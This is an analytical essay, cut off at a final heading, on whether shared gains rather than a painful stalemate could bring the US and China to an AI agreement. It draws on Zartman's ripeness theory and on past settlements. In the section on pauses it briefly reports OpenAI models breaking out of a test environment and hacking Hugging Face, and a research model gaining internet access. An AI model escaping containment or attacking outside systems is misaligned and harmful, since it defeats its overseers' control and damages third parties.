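# Mutually enticing opportunities: can shared gains bring about AI agreements without a hurting stalemate?

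## Ripeness, hurting stalemates and what a pause changes

Ripeness theory, which comes from the study of war and mediation, tries to explain when the parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate in earnest. Its central claim is that rivals who have rejected settlements for years will accept one when continuing to fight has become both hopeless and painful. The political scientist I. William Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, contrasts this with an older school of thought, which holds that a settlement depends mainly on the substance of the proposals. He accepts that substance matters but argues that good proposals tend to go unused until the parties find their other options blocked.

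The theory is relevant to a debate about artificial intelligence that ran through much of 2026. Companies in the United States make the most capable AI systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Some of the people who build or study these systems want development to slow down, and some want the two governments to agree on limits. A pause might reduce the danger for a while, but it might also remove the governments' reason to sign an agreement.

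### The stalemate and the way out

Zartman requires two things for a conflict to be ripe. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts every party and that none can win by escalating. The parties need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. A recent or approaching catastrophe sharpens the pain. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau, flat and without relief, and the catastrophe to a precipice at its edge, but a stalemate can hurt even when no catastrophe is near.

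The other requirement is a way out, which means that each party senses that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. They don't need particular terms in mind. If they are hurting but see no way out, they carry on as before.

Game theory gives a compact version of the same idea, and Zartman uses it: the parties stop seeing a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing a game of chicken. The two games differ in a single ranking. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather fight a fighting opponent than give way alone, so both fight. In chicken, where two drivers steer at each other, the collision is the worst outcome for both, worse even than swerving alone. A stalemate that hurts enough moves "we both fight on" from third place to last. (Chicken has a danger of its own, since each driver hopes that the other will swerve first.)

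Both requirements are perceptions. A hurting stalemate exists only when the leaders on both sides believe they are in one, even if the impasse is already obvious to every outsider, and their belief can rest on flimsy evidence. Perception matters because a stalemate is partly a forecast that things can't go on as they are, which no present fact can settle. Zartman's example is South Africa between 1990 and 1994, where both sides negotiated more because of a catastrophe they saw coming than because of present casualties. This may be the most useful case he mentions for AI, since most of the feared harm from AI also lies in the future.

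Facts still matter because perceptions are usually based on them. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a manual for mediators by Zartman and de Soto, lists signs to look for: costs that rise past the level a government had called acceptable, spending that crowds out things people want, and casualties in groups that the leadership cares about. It gives special weight to failed escalation, because a party learns from a failed offensive that it can't win, whereas threats and war plans show only that it still hopes to. The manual also tells mediators to ask whether a conflict is active or "merely frozen in inactivity".

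Ripeness is, in Zartman's words, a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for opening negotiations. The parties or a mediator must still act on it, and many ripe moments pass unused when the parties lose faith in a deal or a new weapon or ally revives their hope of winning. Each side also needs leaders who can speak for it and make it comply.

The claim that ripeness is *necessary* is more contestable. Enemies do meet without it, to rest and rearm or to placate an outside power, and Zartman has to set such meetings aside as not serious. Several critics have called the theory circular. If failed talks always turn out to have been unserious or unripe, nothing could count against it. Zartman replies that one can look for signs of ripeness, such as leaders' statements about pain and about the other side's willingness to deal, independently of how the talks end. That seems a fair answer, but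 he grants that the theory remains weak as a forecasting tool. It can't predict when a ripe moment will arrive, or when a party under pressure will stop trying to break out and start looking for terms.

### Angola and Namibia, 1987–88

Chester Crocker, the US assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, spent years mediating a deal under which Cuban troops would leave Angola, South African troops would leave Namibia, and Namibia would become independent. For most of that time, none of the parties felt stuck enough to agree to it.

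Crocker, in a memoir that Zartman quotes at length, dates the turning point to the second half of 1987, when both sides escalated in southern Angola. Massive Cuban reinforcements arrived at the end of the year, and the position at the town of Cuito Cuanavale did not change. Clashes in the south-east from November and in the south-west the following May ended in a draw. Crocker still found the climate unfavourable in December, but by the end of January he thought the negotiation was about to change for good. Angolan, Cuban and South African representatives met in London in early May 1988. More fighting in June confirmed that neither army could move the other.

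The order of events doesn't quite fit the theory, since the London meeting came before the June clashes. Crocker himself described the stalemate as both the reflection and the cause of political decisions. He was also writing afterwards, as the mediator who had succeeded, and turning points are easier to see in hindsight. Still, the case roughly follows the sequence the theory predicts, with two escalations and two failures followed by a meeting that had not been possible a few months earlier.

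### Two limits that Zartman saw

Ripeness depends on conflict, an implication Zartman calls "sobering". Prevention looks unpromising because parties who are not yet hurting have little reason to negotiate. Anyone who wants to ripen a conflict deliberately must escalate it to a stalemate and then further, until the stalemate hurts, which is why Zartman calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship".

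This nearly rules out applying the theory to an AI treaty, which would be meant to prevent a disaster. On a strict reading, governments would have to wait for the disaster, or for something near enough to frighten both of them at once. South Africa eases this problem somewhat, because it shows that a catastrophe both sides expect can have the same effect as one that has happened. But Zartman adds that conflicts not settled early seem to have to become very intense before the parties feel the stalemate.

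Pain is unreliable as well as dangerous, because pressure can harden a party that sees its cause as sacred or its opponent as wicked. During the hostage crisis of 1979–81, the United States was waiting for pressure to work on Iran. But on one reading that Zartman reports, Iran would not negotiate while it saw the United States as applying pressure, because it took pressure as evidence that Washington had not repented.

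The other limit of ripeness is that it explains only how talks open, not whether they end in a lasting settlement. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) distinguishes push from pull. The push is present pain, which brings the parties to the table. The pull is the attraction of a better future, which the negotiators must create during the talks by working out a resolving formula, meaning terms that deal with the issues in dispute. Those terms must be good enough to count as a mutually enticing opportunity, a settlement that all parties see as better for them than the status quo.

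When only a hurting stalemate pushes the parties to agree, they do the minimum. They agree to stop shooting, the pain fades, and the agreement lasts until one of them thinks it can win after all. Zartman's examples include the Lusaka agreement of 1984, an earlier truce in the same southern African conflict that Crocker was mediating. It suspended the violence without resolving the dispute, and three years later the armies were escalating again.

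### Three kinds of pause

A pause, in the AI debate, is a temporary halt or slowdown in developing the most capable systems, by companies or by states. People use the word for at least three different things:

- **One company's halt.** A developer stops some of its own work for its own reasons and restarts when it likes. Its competitors carry on.
- **An informal halt among rivals.** Several developers slow down at about the same time, each watching the others, with no agreement between them.
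- **An agreed halt between states.** Governments commit their developers to stop or slow down, on stated terms and preferably with some way of checking.

Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary of a report proposing that laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to effective verification. According to the report, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

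By early December 2026, only companies had paused any AI work, and only in part. In July, AI models belonging to the American developer OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November, its rival Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model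 training, urges AI guardrails*. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Whether rivals have informally halted depends on how loosely one defines a halt. In August the columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when every driver slows down and nobody overtakes. This was his impression, and he noted that there was no formal agreement. There is even less sign of a halt between states. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and ordered its delay, also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants it to go more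 slowly.

### What a pause does to the pain

The pain of an AI race is mostly the fear that a system will escape control or that the rival will win. A pause directly reduces the fear of an accident, and a mutual pause also eases the fear of losing. Easing these fears is the purpose of a pause, but it creates a problem for anyone who also wants a treaty, because the fears were pushing the rivals to negotiate.

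A pause can end in what Zartman calls a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", or comfortable stalemate, which is a deadlock that the parties can live with. He reasons that if the absence of a solution doesn't hurt, the situation is workable. It keeps the future open and requires no risky decision, whereas a treaty would require one. In terms of the two games, the pause removes the collision, so each side ranks "no agreement" higher again and sees swerving as needlessly generous.

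How serious this is depends on the kind of pause. The company halts of 2026 look too small to have relieved governments of much pain. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. An informal halt among rivals is more worrying, because governments could convince themselves that the industry was handling the problem while every developer remained free to restart at any time. An agreed halt between states would relieve the most pain and would at least be an agreement, but if it only paused development, it would have the same weakness as the Lusaka truce.

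The side that is ahead may find a slowdown especially comfortable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow American developers. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead, without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The article acknowledges caveats to these estimates, but if they are roughly right, Washington could have a slower race and keep its lead, and would have little reason to make concessions to get Beijing to sign an agreement. Beijing would presumably like this arrangement less, but its discontent alone would not create a hurting stalemate, which requires both sides to be hurting.

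But a pause might also help bring about an agreement. Lifland wants the pause to come first, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation for an international slowdown. In Zartman's terms, the pause would weaken the push from a hurting stalemate but strengthen the way out, because each side needs to believe that the other is willing to deal. In a loose parallel from war, Zartman and de Soto describe how Iraq in 1988 repeatedly broke into Iranian territory, withdrew, and called for negotiations, which Iran then entered. Iraq had shown that it could go further and preferred not to. A leading developer or state that stops when it could plainly continue sends a similar message.

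Iran knew that the Iraqis could come back. Likewise, a pause works as a signal only while a restart remains believable and alarming. A halt with a near end date therefore probably does less harm to ripeness than an open-ended one, during which people gradually forget about the precipice.

Pausing causes new pain. OpenAI, for example, wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. But a party can end this pain alone by starting again, whereas a hurting stalemate drives parties to negotiate because they have no such exit. On its own, the pain of a pause pushes them towards breaking it.

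So a designer who wants a pause to lead to a treaty can't count on the pain of a stalemate to push the parties into talks, and deliberately raising that pain again would defeat the purpose of pausing. That leaves the appeal of a better outcome. Zartman hoped that an attractive outcome might be "the other entry door to negotiation", but he found few examples. In 2007 he judged that openings of this kind do not seem to play a major or frequent role in starting talks. His evidence comes from wars, many of them civil wars, where the parties were already suffering badly. Can an attractive outcome bring rivals to negotiate when they are no longer hurting?

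## How to recognise a mutually enticing opportunity

The term "mutually enticing opportunity" covers two claims, and there is much less evidence for one than for the other. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose two neighbouring states dispute a stretch of border with a gas field beneath it, and no company will drill there until the states agree where the border runs.

Suppose the dispute does neither state much harm. Soldiers watch each other across a fence, nobody dies, and both governments could leave things that way for another thirty years. If they start talking because they want the gas, the attraction of the gas has started the negotiation without a hurting stalemate. If instead years of skirmishes have exhausted both armies and the governments start talking to stop their losses, a hurting stalemate has started the negotiation. The gas matters later, when their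 desire for it leads them to settle the border rather than stop at a ceasefire.

An AI treaty negotiated during a pause may need attraction to do both jobs, since the pause eases the pain.

### Opening talks and closing them

Zartman wrote in 2000 that "few examples have been found in reality" of attraction opening a negotiation. His clearest example is the start of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East in the early 1990s. He adds, more tentatively, border disputes that neighbours got past because they wanted to develop the region together. He had been harsher about Madrid a few years earlier. *The Combined Ripeness Model* (Gunter, 2011), a survey of ripeness theories, reports that in 1997 Zartman called this kind of opening "contrived ripeness" and questioned whether it was a valid strategy.

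Even in the rare cases Zartman accepts, he describes the parties' deadlock as tiring, though not painful, which suggests that attraction wasn't their only motive. He also collects several ideas about what might attract parties to an agreement. They may see a way to share power, or to win with fewer losses than by fighting (both sides can believe this at once). They may want better relations with the mediator. Or the dispute may matter less to them than it did, so that it no longer seems worth the bad relations it causes. The last two look unpromising for AI, which leaves gains from the agreement itself. There is no obvious mediator whose favour both Washington and Beijing want, and the issue is hardly becoming less important to them.

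Zartman is much more confident that attraction helps conclude negotiations. His Proposition 6 is that the parties must perceive an enticing opportunity for talks to continue until the conflict is successfully concluded, though perceiving one doesn't guarantee success. He credits the idea partly to Thomas Ohlson's 1998 work on war and peace at Uppsala University. On this view, a stalemate alone can't change how enemies think about living with each other afterwards.

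That takes a resolving formula, which Zartman contrasts with an "agreeing formula", the minimum that both sides can accept, such as a ceasefire. A resolving formula deals with the dispute, any issues the settlement leaves unresolved, and the risk that the conflict returns. It also gives the parties new reasons to depend on each other. Several such formulas may be available at once, and an outsider could call each of them fair, but Zartman thinks only one at any moment is attractive enough to draw the parties in.

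Negotiators rarely reach such a formula by splitting the difference. Zartman says it takes at least compensation, which brings new items into the trade, and also construction, which redefines the issue so that both sides' needs can be met. In the border example, drawing the line through the middle of the gas field would be a concession by each side. Giving river rights to the state that gets less gas would be compensation. Putting the whole field under a joint company, so that the exact line matters less, would be construction.

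In AI, a promise by two governments not to train larger models for six months would be an agreeing formula. A resolving formula would have to address why they were racing, including each side's fear of the other's lead, and specify what happens when the six months end.

### Does the pain have to last?

Zartman changed his account of how an attractive outcome brings a negotiation to a close. In 2000, he wrote that the push of a stalemate "has to be replaced by a pull factor". In the later chapter, he wrote that the push "has to be accompanied by a pull factor", and that negotiators need to maintain the pressure of the stalemate once talks have begun.

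The change is smaller than it looks. He had already warned in 2000 that parties who stop feeling stuck may recover their hope of winning and walk out. In 2007 he still described the enticing opportunity as taking over from the stalemate in producing movement. But a designer who took the wording literally would plan a pause differently depending on which version they followed.

If the prospect of shared gains can replace pain as the reason to negotiate, the pain only has to last until negotiators have something better to offer. A pause could begin once talks were under way and a good offer had been made, and it would do little harm if the parties' fear then faded. Pausing earlier would be a mistake, because the parties would lose their reason to talk before they had seen what they could gain from an agreement.

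If push and pull have to work together, a pause is riskier, because even a generous offer would become less persuasive as the parties began to feel safe. That strengthens the case for a pause with an end date or stated conditions for restarting development. The governments would not have to restart it. Zartman writes that "the potential for renewed hostilities" keeps the parties in a peace process negotiating in good faith, though he also thinks that they usually return to combat a few times before it ends.

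Zartman's argument for keeping up the pressure comes largely from civil wars. Rebels have little to bargain with except violence, so if they agree to a ceasefire, they give up their main leverage before gaining anything in return. Zartman notes that states are different, since they can make a truce without endangering their existence. A government that paused its AI programme would still have other things to bargain with. His other argument, that a party which feels safe may start to think it can win after all, applies to states as much as to rebels. The 2007 wording therefore seems safer to plan on, although a treaty between states may need less pressure than a peace with rebels.

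### Openings without a shared stalemate

Mitchell (1995), in *Cutting Losses*, includes the enticing opportunity among four models of how a conflict becomes ripe. According to Gunter's summary, the others are the hurting stalemate, the approaching catastrophe, which Zartman treats together with the stalemate, and entrapment. In entrapment, a party's losses at first keep it fighting, because it comes to believe that only complete victory can justify them. It turns to negotiation when its resources run low and it wants to save what is left. Gunter objects that this is only a slower way to reach a hurting stalemate, which seems right. But entrapment is still relevant to AI, because a government or company that has spent heavily on the race may feel that stopping would waste the money.

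In the enticing opportunity model, Mitchell writes, leaders shift their attention to "new benefits rather than existing or anticipated costs". Drawing on Crocker's experience as a mediator, he lists conditions that favour this shift, including new channels of communication, unofficial talks, and a sense on both sides that acting alone is unacceptable. The last condition is also part of a stalemate, since both parties have given up on getting what they want by themselves, though they may not be hurting.

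The logic of ripeness theory allows for two further exceptions. The first is a mild conflict. War produces anger and a sense of sacrifice that make compromise difficult, and a hurting stalemate helps to wear these down. When there has been little fighting, there is less of either to wear down. The second is a lopsided war that ends in a negotiated surrender. Only the losing side is hurting, and it makes concessions to stop its losses. The winning side accepts them to avoid further fighting.

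The exception for mild conflicts matters more for AI. The United States and China are rivals in AI but are not at war over it, so neither government would have to justify concessions to bereaved families, which makes compromise easier. But compromise is also less urgent, because a government loses little by leaving a mild conflict unsettled.

Negotiated surrender is a less relevant model, but it exposes a gap in the definition of an enticing opportunity. An army that surrenders on terms prefers those terms to the status quo, so the surrender would count as an enticing opportunity for the losing side, although nobody would say that attraction drew them in. The definition doesn't distinguish a good settlement from one that is only better than a dreadful status quo. Anyone who claims that attraction led the parties to negotiate therefore has to show that they could have tolerated the status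 quo.

### Motivation and optimism

Ripeness theory poses a yes-or-no question about both parties together. The psychologist Dean Pruitt reworked it into readiness theory, which rates each party separately and by degree. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, explains readiness mainly by two factors. Motivation is a party's wish to end the conflict, and it grows when the party sees that it isn't winning and when the costs or risks become intolerable. Optimism is its belief that negotiation can produce an agreement both sides will accept. (Overwhelming pressure from powerful outsiders can force even pessimists into talks.)

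Because each party has its own score, the two can negotiate for different reasons. Gunter reports Pruitt's reading of the Paris talks on Vietnam, in which the United States was in a hurting stalemate while North Vietnam saw an enticing opportunity. Zartman's original theory doesn't allow for this mixture, since it requires a stalemate that hurts both.

The two factors can also compensate for each other within one party. Gunter multiplies motivation (M) by optimism (O), and a party is ready to negotiate once M × O reaches some threshold S. In his invented example, a party with a motivation of 3 needs an optimism of 7 to reach a threshold of 21, though he acknowledges that it is unclear what 21 would mean.

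The same invented numbers can illustrate a pause. Suppose both factors run from 0 to 10, and before the pause a government has a motivation of 7 and an optimism of 3, which is just enough. The pause calms its fears, and motivation falls to 3. Optimism must now rise to 7, which might happen if the pause convinces the government that its rival is serious. If motivation falls to 2, optimism would have to reach 10.5, which is above the maximum, and if motivation falls to zero, no level of optimism is enough.

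Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but it matters whether motivation and optimism are multiplied or added. If they were added, a very hopeful party with no wish to end the conflict could still be ready to negotiate. Pruitt gives no formula in his 2015 article, but he predicts that a party lacking motivation will discount its optimism and forget it, which fits multiplication better. He also warns that such a party may read conciliatory behaviour as weakness and fight harder. A pause meant to signal good faith could have the same effect on a rival that was not already looking for a way out of the race.

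This is a problem for anyone who hopes to open talks with an attractive offer, because it is not obvious where such an offer fits in the theory. The sources of motivation that Pruitt names in 2015 are all unpleasant. An earlier version of his theory, as Zartman describes it, also included a positive source, which was that each party depends on the other to reach a goal. In 2015 this dependence returns as "positive interdependence", but its main role is now to make optimism easier to build.

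Pruitt defines positive dependence as needing the other side's help to reach an important goal. Under negative dependence, all the other side can offer is to stop doing harm. He argues that parties that are positively dependent on each other find it easier to meet, trust each other and start negotiating. He bases this on three ethnic conflicts and on experiments, including one he ran in 1967.

In that experiment, pairs of students repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma for money. If both cooperated, each got 12 units. If both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 18 and the other player nothing. But the students didn't see the game in this form. They saw one of two versions, which showed what each choice would do for the player who made it and for the other player:

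| Version | Choice | You get | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Cooperate | 0 | 12 |
| Helping | Defect | 6 | 0 |
| Harming | Cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Harming | Defect | 12 | −6 |

The total payoffs are the same in both versions. If both players cooperate, for example, each gets 12. In the helping version, 0 comes from their own choice and 12 from the other player's, while in the harming version 6 comes from each player's choice. Yet the students overwhelmingly cooperated in the helping version and defected in the harming version.

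The result suggests that people find an arrangement more attractive when they see it as an exchange of help than as an exchange of restraint. If that holds for governments, they would more readily accept a treaty in which each side supplies something the other wants than one in which each merely refrains from something, even if the two were worth the same. Students playing for money are very different from governments dealing with security, and Pruitt grants that real conflicts mix the two kinds of dependence. But a pure pause treaty is close to the harming version, since each side offers only to stop.

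### The charge of circularity

If nobody can tell that an offer is enticing until the parties accept it, then saying "they signed because the offer was enticing" tells us only that they signed. Critics make a similar charge of circularity against ripeness in general, but it is harder to answer for enticing opportunities, and Zartman concedes much of it. He calls his definition "unavoidably soft, judgmental and conclusionary" and allows that an enticing opportunity might be "just another name" for a resolving formula that the parties have adopted.

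This problem is worst for Proposition 6. Governments that freely sign a settlement presumably think signing is better than not signing. If "enticing" means only that, the proposition is true of every voluntary settlement but doesn't explain why any of them happened.

Zartman replies that many definitions in social science work this way. The standard definition of power, for instance, is the ability to move another party in an intended direction, which an observer can also confirm only from the result. He argues that his own definition is valuable for identifying what an attractive settlement must contain, so that negotiators know what to work towards, rather than for prediction. The comparison with power doesn't help much, since another circular definition doesn't make his any less circular. His point about negotiators is better, but a list of what a settlement must contain is useful only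 if somebody can check for those things in advance.

Zartman's chapter supports a stronger reply. An outsider can read a proposed text and judge whether it deals with the issues in dispute, but whether the parties want what it offers is a separate question. Zartman says an outsider can tell whether the parties "should" see their interest in a formula, but not whether they will. A text that deals with the issues often fails to offer what the parties want. He names several conflicts, including Cyprus, in which parties preferred the status quo and so turned down formulas that he considers objectively good and fair.

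Once these are separate, Proposition 6 can become a testable prediction that agreements last longer when they deal with the underlying dispute and when leaders on each side valued the gains before signing. To test this, observers would have to record their judgements before the signing. Gunter reports that the biggest criticism of ripeness is that people mostly recognise it in retrospect. An enticing opportunity is even easier to discover afterwards.

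### Five signs to look for before anyone signs

The checklist below applies Zartman's method for identifying ripeness to gains, comparing what leaders say with objective evidence. It is a working tool that nobody has validated. Cantekin (2016) suggests using readiness theory to understand each party separately, then ripeness theory to see how the parties fit together, and the checklist follows that order. The first four signs concern each side separately, and the fifth concerns what each side believes about the other.

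1. **Leaders name the gain as a reason to talk.** They should name something specific that they want from an agreement. If they speak only of danger and cost, the evidence points to push. Statements to their own officials and supporters count for more than statements at summits, where everybody is in favour of cooperation. Silence is harder to interpret, because leaders often hide their interest in a deal from supporters who would object. When a reporter exposed a secret channel between British intelligence and Sinn Fein, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army, the leaders on both sides hurried to excuse themselves, as Pruitt recounts. An observer who has only public statements should therefore treat this sign as useful when present and inconclusive when absent.

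2. **The gain depends on agreement.** A government that can get the same thing alone, or from an ally, has no reason to sign for it. The test is to ask what each side would have in a few years without a treaty, and to subtract that from what the treaty offers. In the border example the gas passes easily, because no company will drill before the states agree. Many things that diplomats call benefits of cooperation would fail. The dependence also has to outlast the signing. Pruitt suggests that the Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians may have failed partly because the Palestinian leadership no longer depended on Israel in the same way once the last implementing agreement was in place.

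3. **The people who decide want it.** A country may gain from a treaty while the officials who could block it gain nothing. Stephen Stedman, who studied the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, found that the military wing of each party mattered most in perceiving a stalemate, as Zartman reports. The same may be true of gains. The political scientist Richard Haass, in Gunter's summary, adds that leaders must be able to persuade their constituents that an agreement serves the national interest. For an AI treaty, an observer would list everybody who could stop it, probably including the security services and the leading developers, and write next to each name what that person or body would get. A blank next to a name that matters is a bad sign, however large the total benefit.

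4. **They rank it above waiting.** Wanting something is not the same as wanting it now. Zartman points out that parties compare an uncertain settlement with a status quo they know much better, and in the failed negotiations he reviews, comfort in the status quo is a recurring reason for refusal. Evidence of a real preference would be a government that gives something up to keep the talks moving, for example by postponing a step it had planned or overruling a ministry. Praise for a proposal followed by a request for another round of study is evidence of the opposite. Of the five signs, this is the one that a pause is most likely to weaken.

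5. **Each thinks that the other wants it too.** A government that wants a deal but expects the other side to cheat, or to pocket concessions and leave, won't negotiate seriously. Zartman uses the term "requitement" for a party's sense that the other will repay concessions with concessions. In all three conflicts that Pruitt studied, this confidence grew through secret contacts, and there was always more than one channel. When the same conciliatory message arrives through two separate groups of people, it is more likely to be sincere and to have wide support on the sending side. Outsiders can't usually see such channels. They may see the effects, such as a government that makes a modest concession without demanding payment first.

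Each missing sign means a different problem, which a total score would hide. If the gain doesn't depend on agreement, the offer has failed as an enticement, whatever leaders say about it. If one side doubts the other's interest, the offer may be sound and need only better communication. If the decision-makers on one side see nothing in it for themselves, the designer can change the offer. If one side prefers to wait, the problem is harder to fix, because the designer must either improve the offer or make waiting worse, and making waiting worse brings back some of the push of a hurting stalemate.

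An offer can also show all five signs because the parties expect incompatible things from it. Zartman cites Stedman's finding that every party to a settlement may see victory in it, and adds that some will turn out to be wrong. Two governments might both welcome an AI treaty because each privately expects to come out ahead. Both would sign, but the disappointed one would later have a reason to leave. An observer who finds all five signs should therefore ask each side separately what it thinks the other will have gained after five years, and compare the answers.

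## What past settlements and treaties show about the pull of gains

The five signs help an observer judge an offer that nobody has accepted yet. With past cases the outcome is known, and four simpler questions show how much the gains had to do with it:

- **Was anyone hurting?**
- **Could the parties see the gain before talks opened?** A gain that negotiators thought of halfway through can't have brought anyone to the table.
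- **Did the gain help to open the talks or to close them?**
- **Could the parties have had it without an agreement?**

The evidence in ripeness theory usually comes from peace negotiations, but the parties in those negotiations have mostly been hurting. Treaties on science, technology and the environment are closer to an AI treaty, because governments often made them before anyone had suffered much.

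### Madrid, 1991

Zartman uses the Madrid conference as his clearest example of attraction opening a negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the conference, which brought Israel together with its Arab neighbours and the Palestinians. Zartman dates it to 1992, but it opened on 30 October 1991, according to the US State Department's history *The Madrid Conference, 1991* (Office of the Historian). President Bush gave the same date when he welcomed the invitations, in his *Statement Announcing Middle East Peace Conference* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

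The pressure on the parties before the 1991 Madrid conference matters more than the date. Palestinians had been in revolt against Israeli military rule since December 1987. An American peace plan failed in 1988, and a dispute over how to pursue an Israeli one brought down Israel's unity government in March 1990. The Palestine Liberation Organization then lost the goodwill of Egypt, Syria and most of the Gulf states by backing Iraq in the Gulf War, and the United States wanted to reward the Arab governments that had joined its coalition. President Bush also withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees that Israel had requested to help settle Jewish immigrants from the Soviet Union. Yitzhak Shamir, the Israeli prime minister, refused Bush's condition that none of the money pay for new settlement activity in the occupied territories, but the Office of the Historian says the pressure undoubtedly played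 a role in his decision to attend.

The guarantees could be seen as either a pull or a push. They were a gain because Israel wanted them, but Shamir had already asked for them, so withholding them probably felt more like a penalty. They also had nothing to do with what peace would be like. They fit the type of enticement in which a party hopes for better relations with the mediator.

Madrid also fits awkwardly into Zartman's theory. According to the Office of the Historian, the parties mostly repeated their traditional positions and "did not negotiate seriously with each other". Zartman sets aside other meetings that were not serious, but if he did the same with Madrid, he would lose his best example.

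The conference did lead to twelve rounds of talks in Washington between December 1991 and January 1994, according to the Center for Israel Education's *Evaluate the Aftermath of the Conference*. The American secretary of state had promoted an Israeli settlement freeze and an end to the Arab boycott, but neither happened. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, credits Madrid with prompting the secret Oslo talks and leading to Jordan's 1994 peace treaty with Israel, but the State Department's historians write that the parties bypassed the Madrid framework to reach those agreements. Both accounts can be true, since the conference established that the parties could meet openly, even though they reached the agreements outside its framework.

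### When an outsider pays

American money helped Israel and Egypt reach the second Sinai agreement in September 1975, two years after they had fought a war. Israel agreed to withdraw from two mountain passes and an oilfield in the Sinai peninsula, and the United States, which mediated, promised Israel aid, arms and help with oil supplies. American civilians helped to monitor the passes.

Zartman uses this aid as his example of a mediator enlarging the stakes, so that the parties share "a pot that otherwise would have been too small". A mediator can also limit what the parties are able to do, and he puts the American supply of arms to Israel during the 1973 war in this category. The arms helped to produce the stalemate that the aid later helped to end. The United States also applied pressure alongside the aid. Henry Kissinger, its mediator, kept reminding both sides that they had no real alternative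 and that their present course was hurting them. When the talks broke down in March 1975, President Ford announced a reassessment of policy towards Israel and held up new arms deals.

Israel would have received some American aid anyway, but probably not the whole package. The United States and China have no comparable mediator to pay them.

### Peru and Ecuador, 1998

Peru and Ecuador seem to fit Zartman's more tentative example, in which neighbours overcome a border dispute to pursue joint development. They had argued for generations about a remote part of the Amazon basin, where about 78 kilometres of border remained unmarked. They fought over it in 1941, 1981 and early 1995.

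Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States, which had guaranteed an earlier border treaty, arranged a ceasefire and then mediated for more than three years. In October 1998 the presidents of Ecuador and Peru still couldn't agree on the line, so they asked the guarantors to decide it, after both congresses had promised to accept the result. The line mostly followed Peru's position. Ecuador received navigation rights on the Amazon and ownership of one square kilometre at Tiwinza, where its soldiers had fought, though Peru kept sovereignty over the land. The package also included a ten-year plan to develop the border region, with a target of $3 billion from lenders, donors and investors.

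The Tiwinza arrangement is an example of what Zartman calls construction. Sovereignty and ownership usually go together, but the negotiators separated them and gave each side the part it cared about most. The development plan was compensation, and it let Ecuador's president show that the country had gained something in return for accepting a border that many Ecuadorians disliked.

But the 1995 war, rather than either of these, brought the parties to negotiate, and the possibility of another war kept them negotiating. Ecuador was also in economic trouble in 1998, after a fall in oil prices and severe flooding. The investment came in more slowly than planned, but the peace has lasted, which suggests that the settlement didn't depend on the full $3 billion. Perhaps the promise of investment was enough to help the two presidents win support for the deal at home, and peace was worth keeping for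 its own sake.

### Cambodia, 1990–91

The Cambodian conflict is a less familiar case but offers better evidence of the pull of gains. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out its government. Vietnam and the Soviet Union supported the new government in Phnom Penh, while China and the United States supported a coalition of its opponents, which included the ousted regime. *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict* (Amer, 2007) tests ripeness theory separately on the Cambodian parties, the regional governments and the global powers.

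After the last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989, neither Cambodian side could defeat the other. Amer calls this a stalemate but not a hurting one, since neither side faced defeat or found the situation unbearable. The outside powers weren't in a hurting stalemate either. Even so, in August 1990 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a plan for the United Nations to supervise a ceasefire, oversee parts of the administration and run elections. Amer argues that they agreed because relations among the powers were improving and Cambodia had become an obstacle to improving them further.

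The Cambodian parties accepted the plan as a basis for a settlement, then argued about it for months before settling their main disputes between June and September 1991. By then China and Vietnam were close to restoring normal relations, and China had made a Cambodian settlement a condition for doing so. Each Cambodian side could see that it might soon lose its main supporter. Amer thinks they may have feared a hurting stalemate that had not yet arrived, though he warns that it is hard to establish how they saw their situation.

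On this account, the outside powers settled because they were attracted by the gains, and the Cambodians because they feared being abandoned. Amer concludes that ripeness theory has no overall explanatory value for the case. That is fair for the hurting stalemate, which he tested, but he didn't test for an enticing opportunity, and the outside powers behaved much as if they had one. They may not all have been comfortable, though, since Vietnam had faced growing majorities against it in the UN General Assembly throughout the 1980s.

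Better relations could attract Washington and Beijing too. But Cambodia had become a side issue for the great powers by 1990, and they gave up little by settling it. Advanced AI is much closer to the centre of the rivalry between the US and China.

### The Kerry talks, 2013–14

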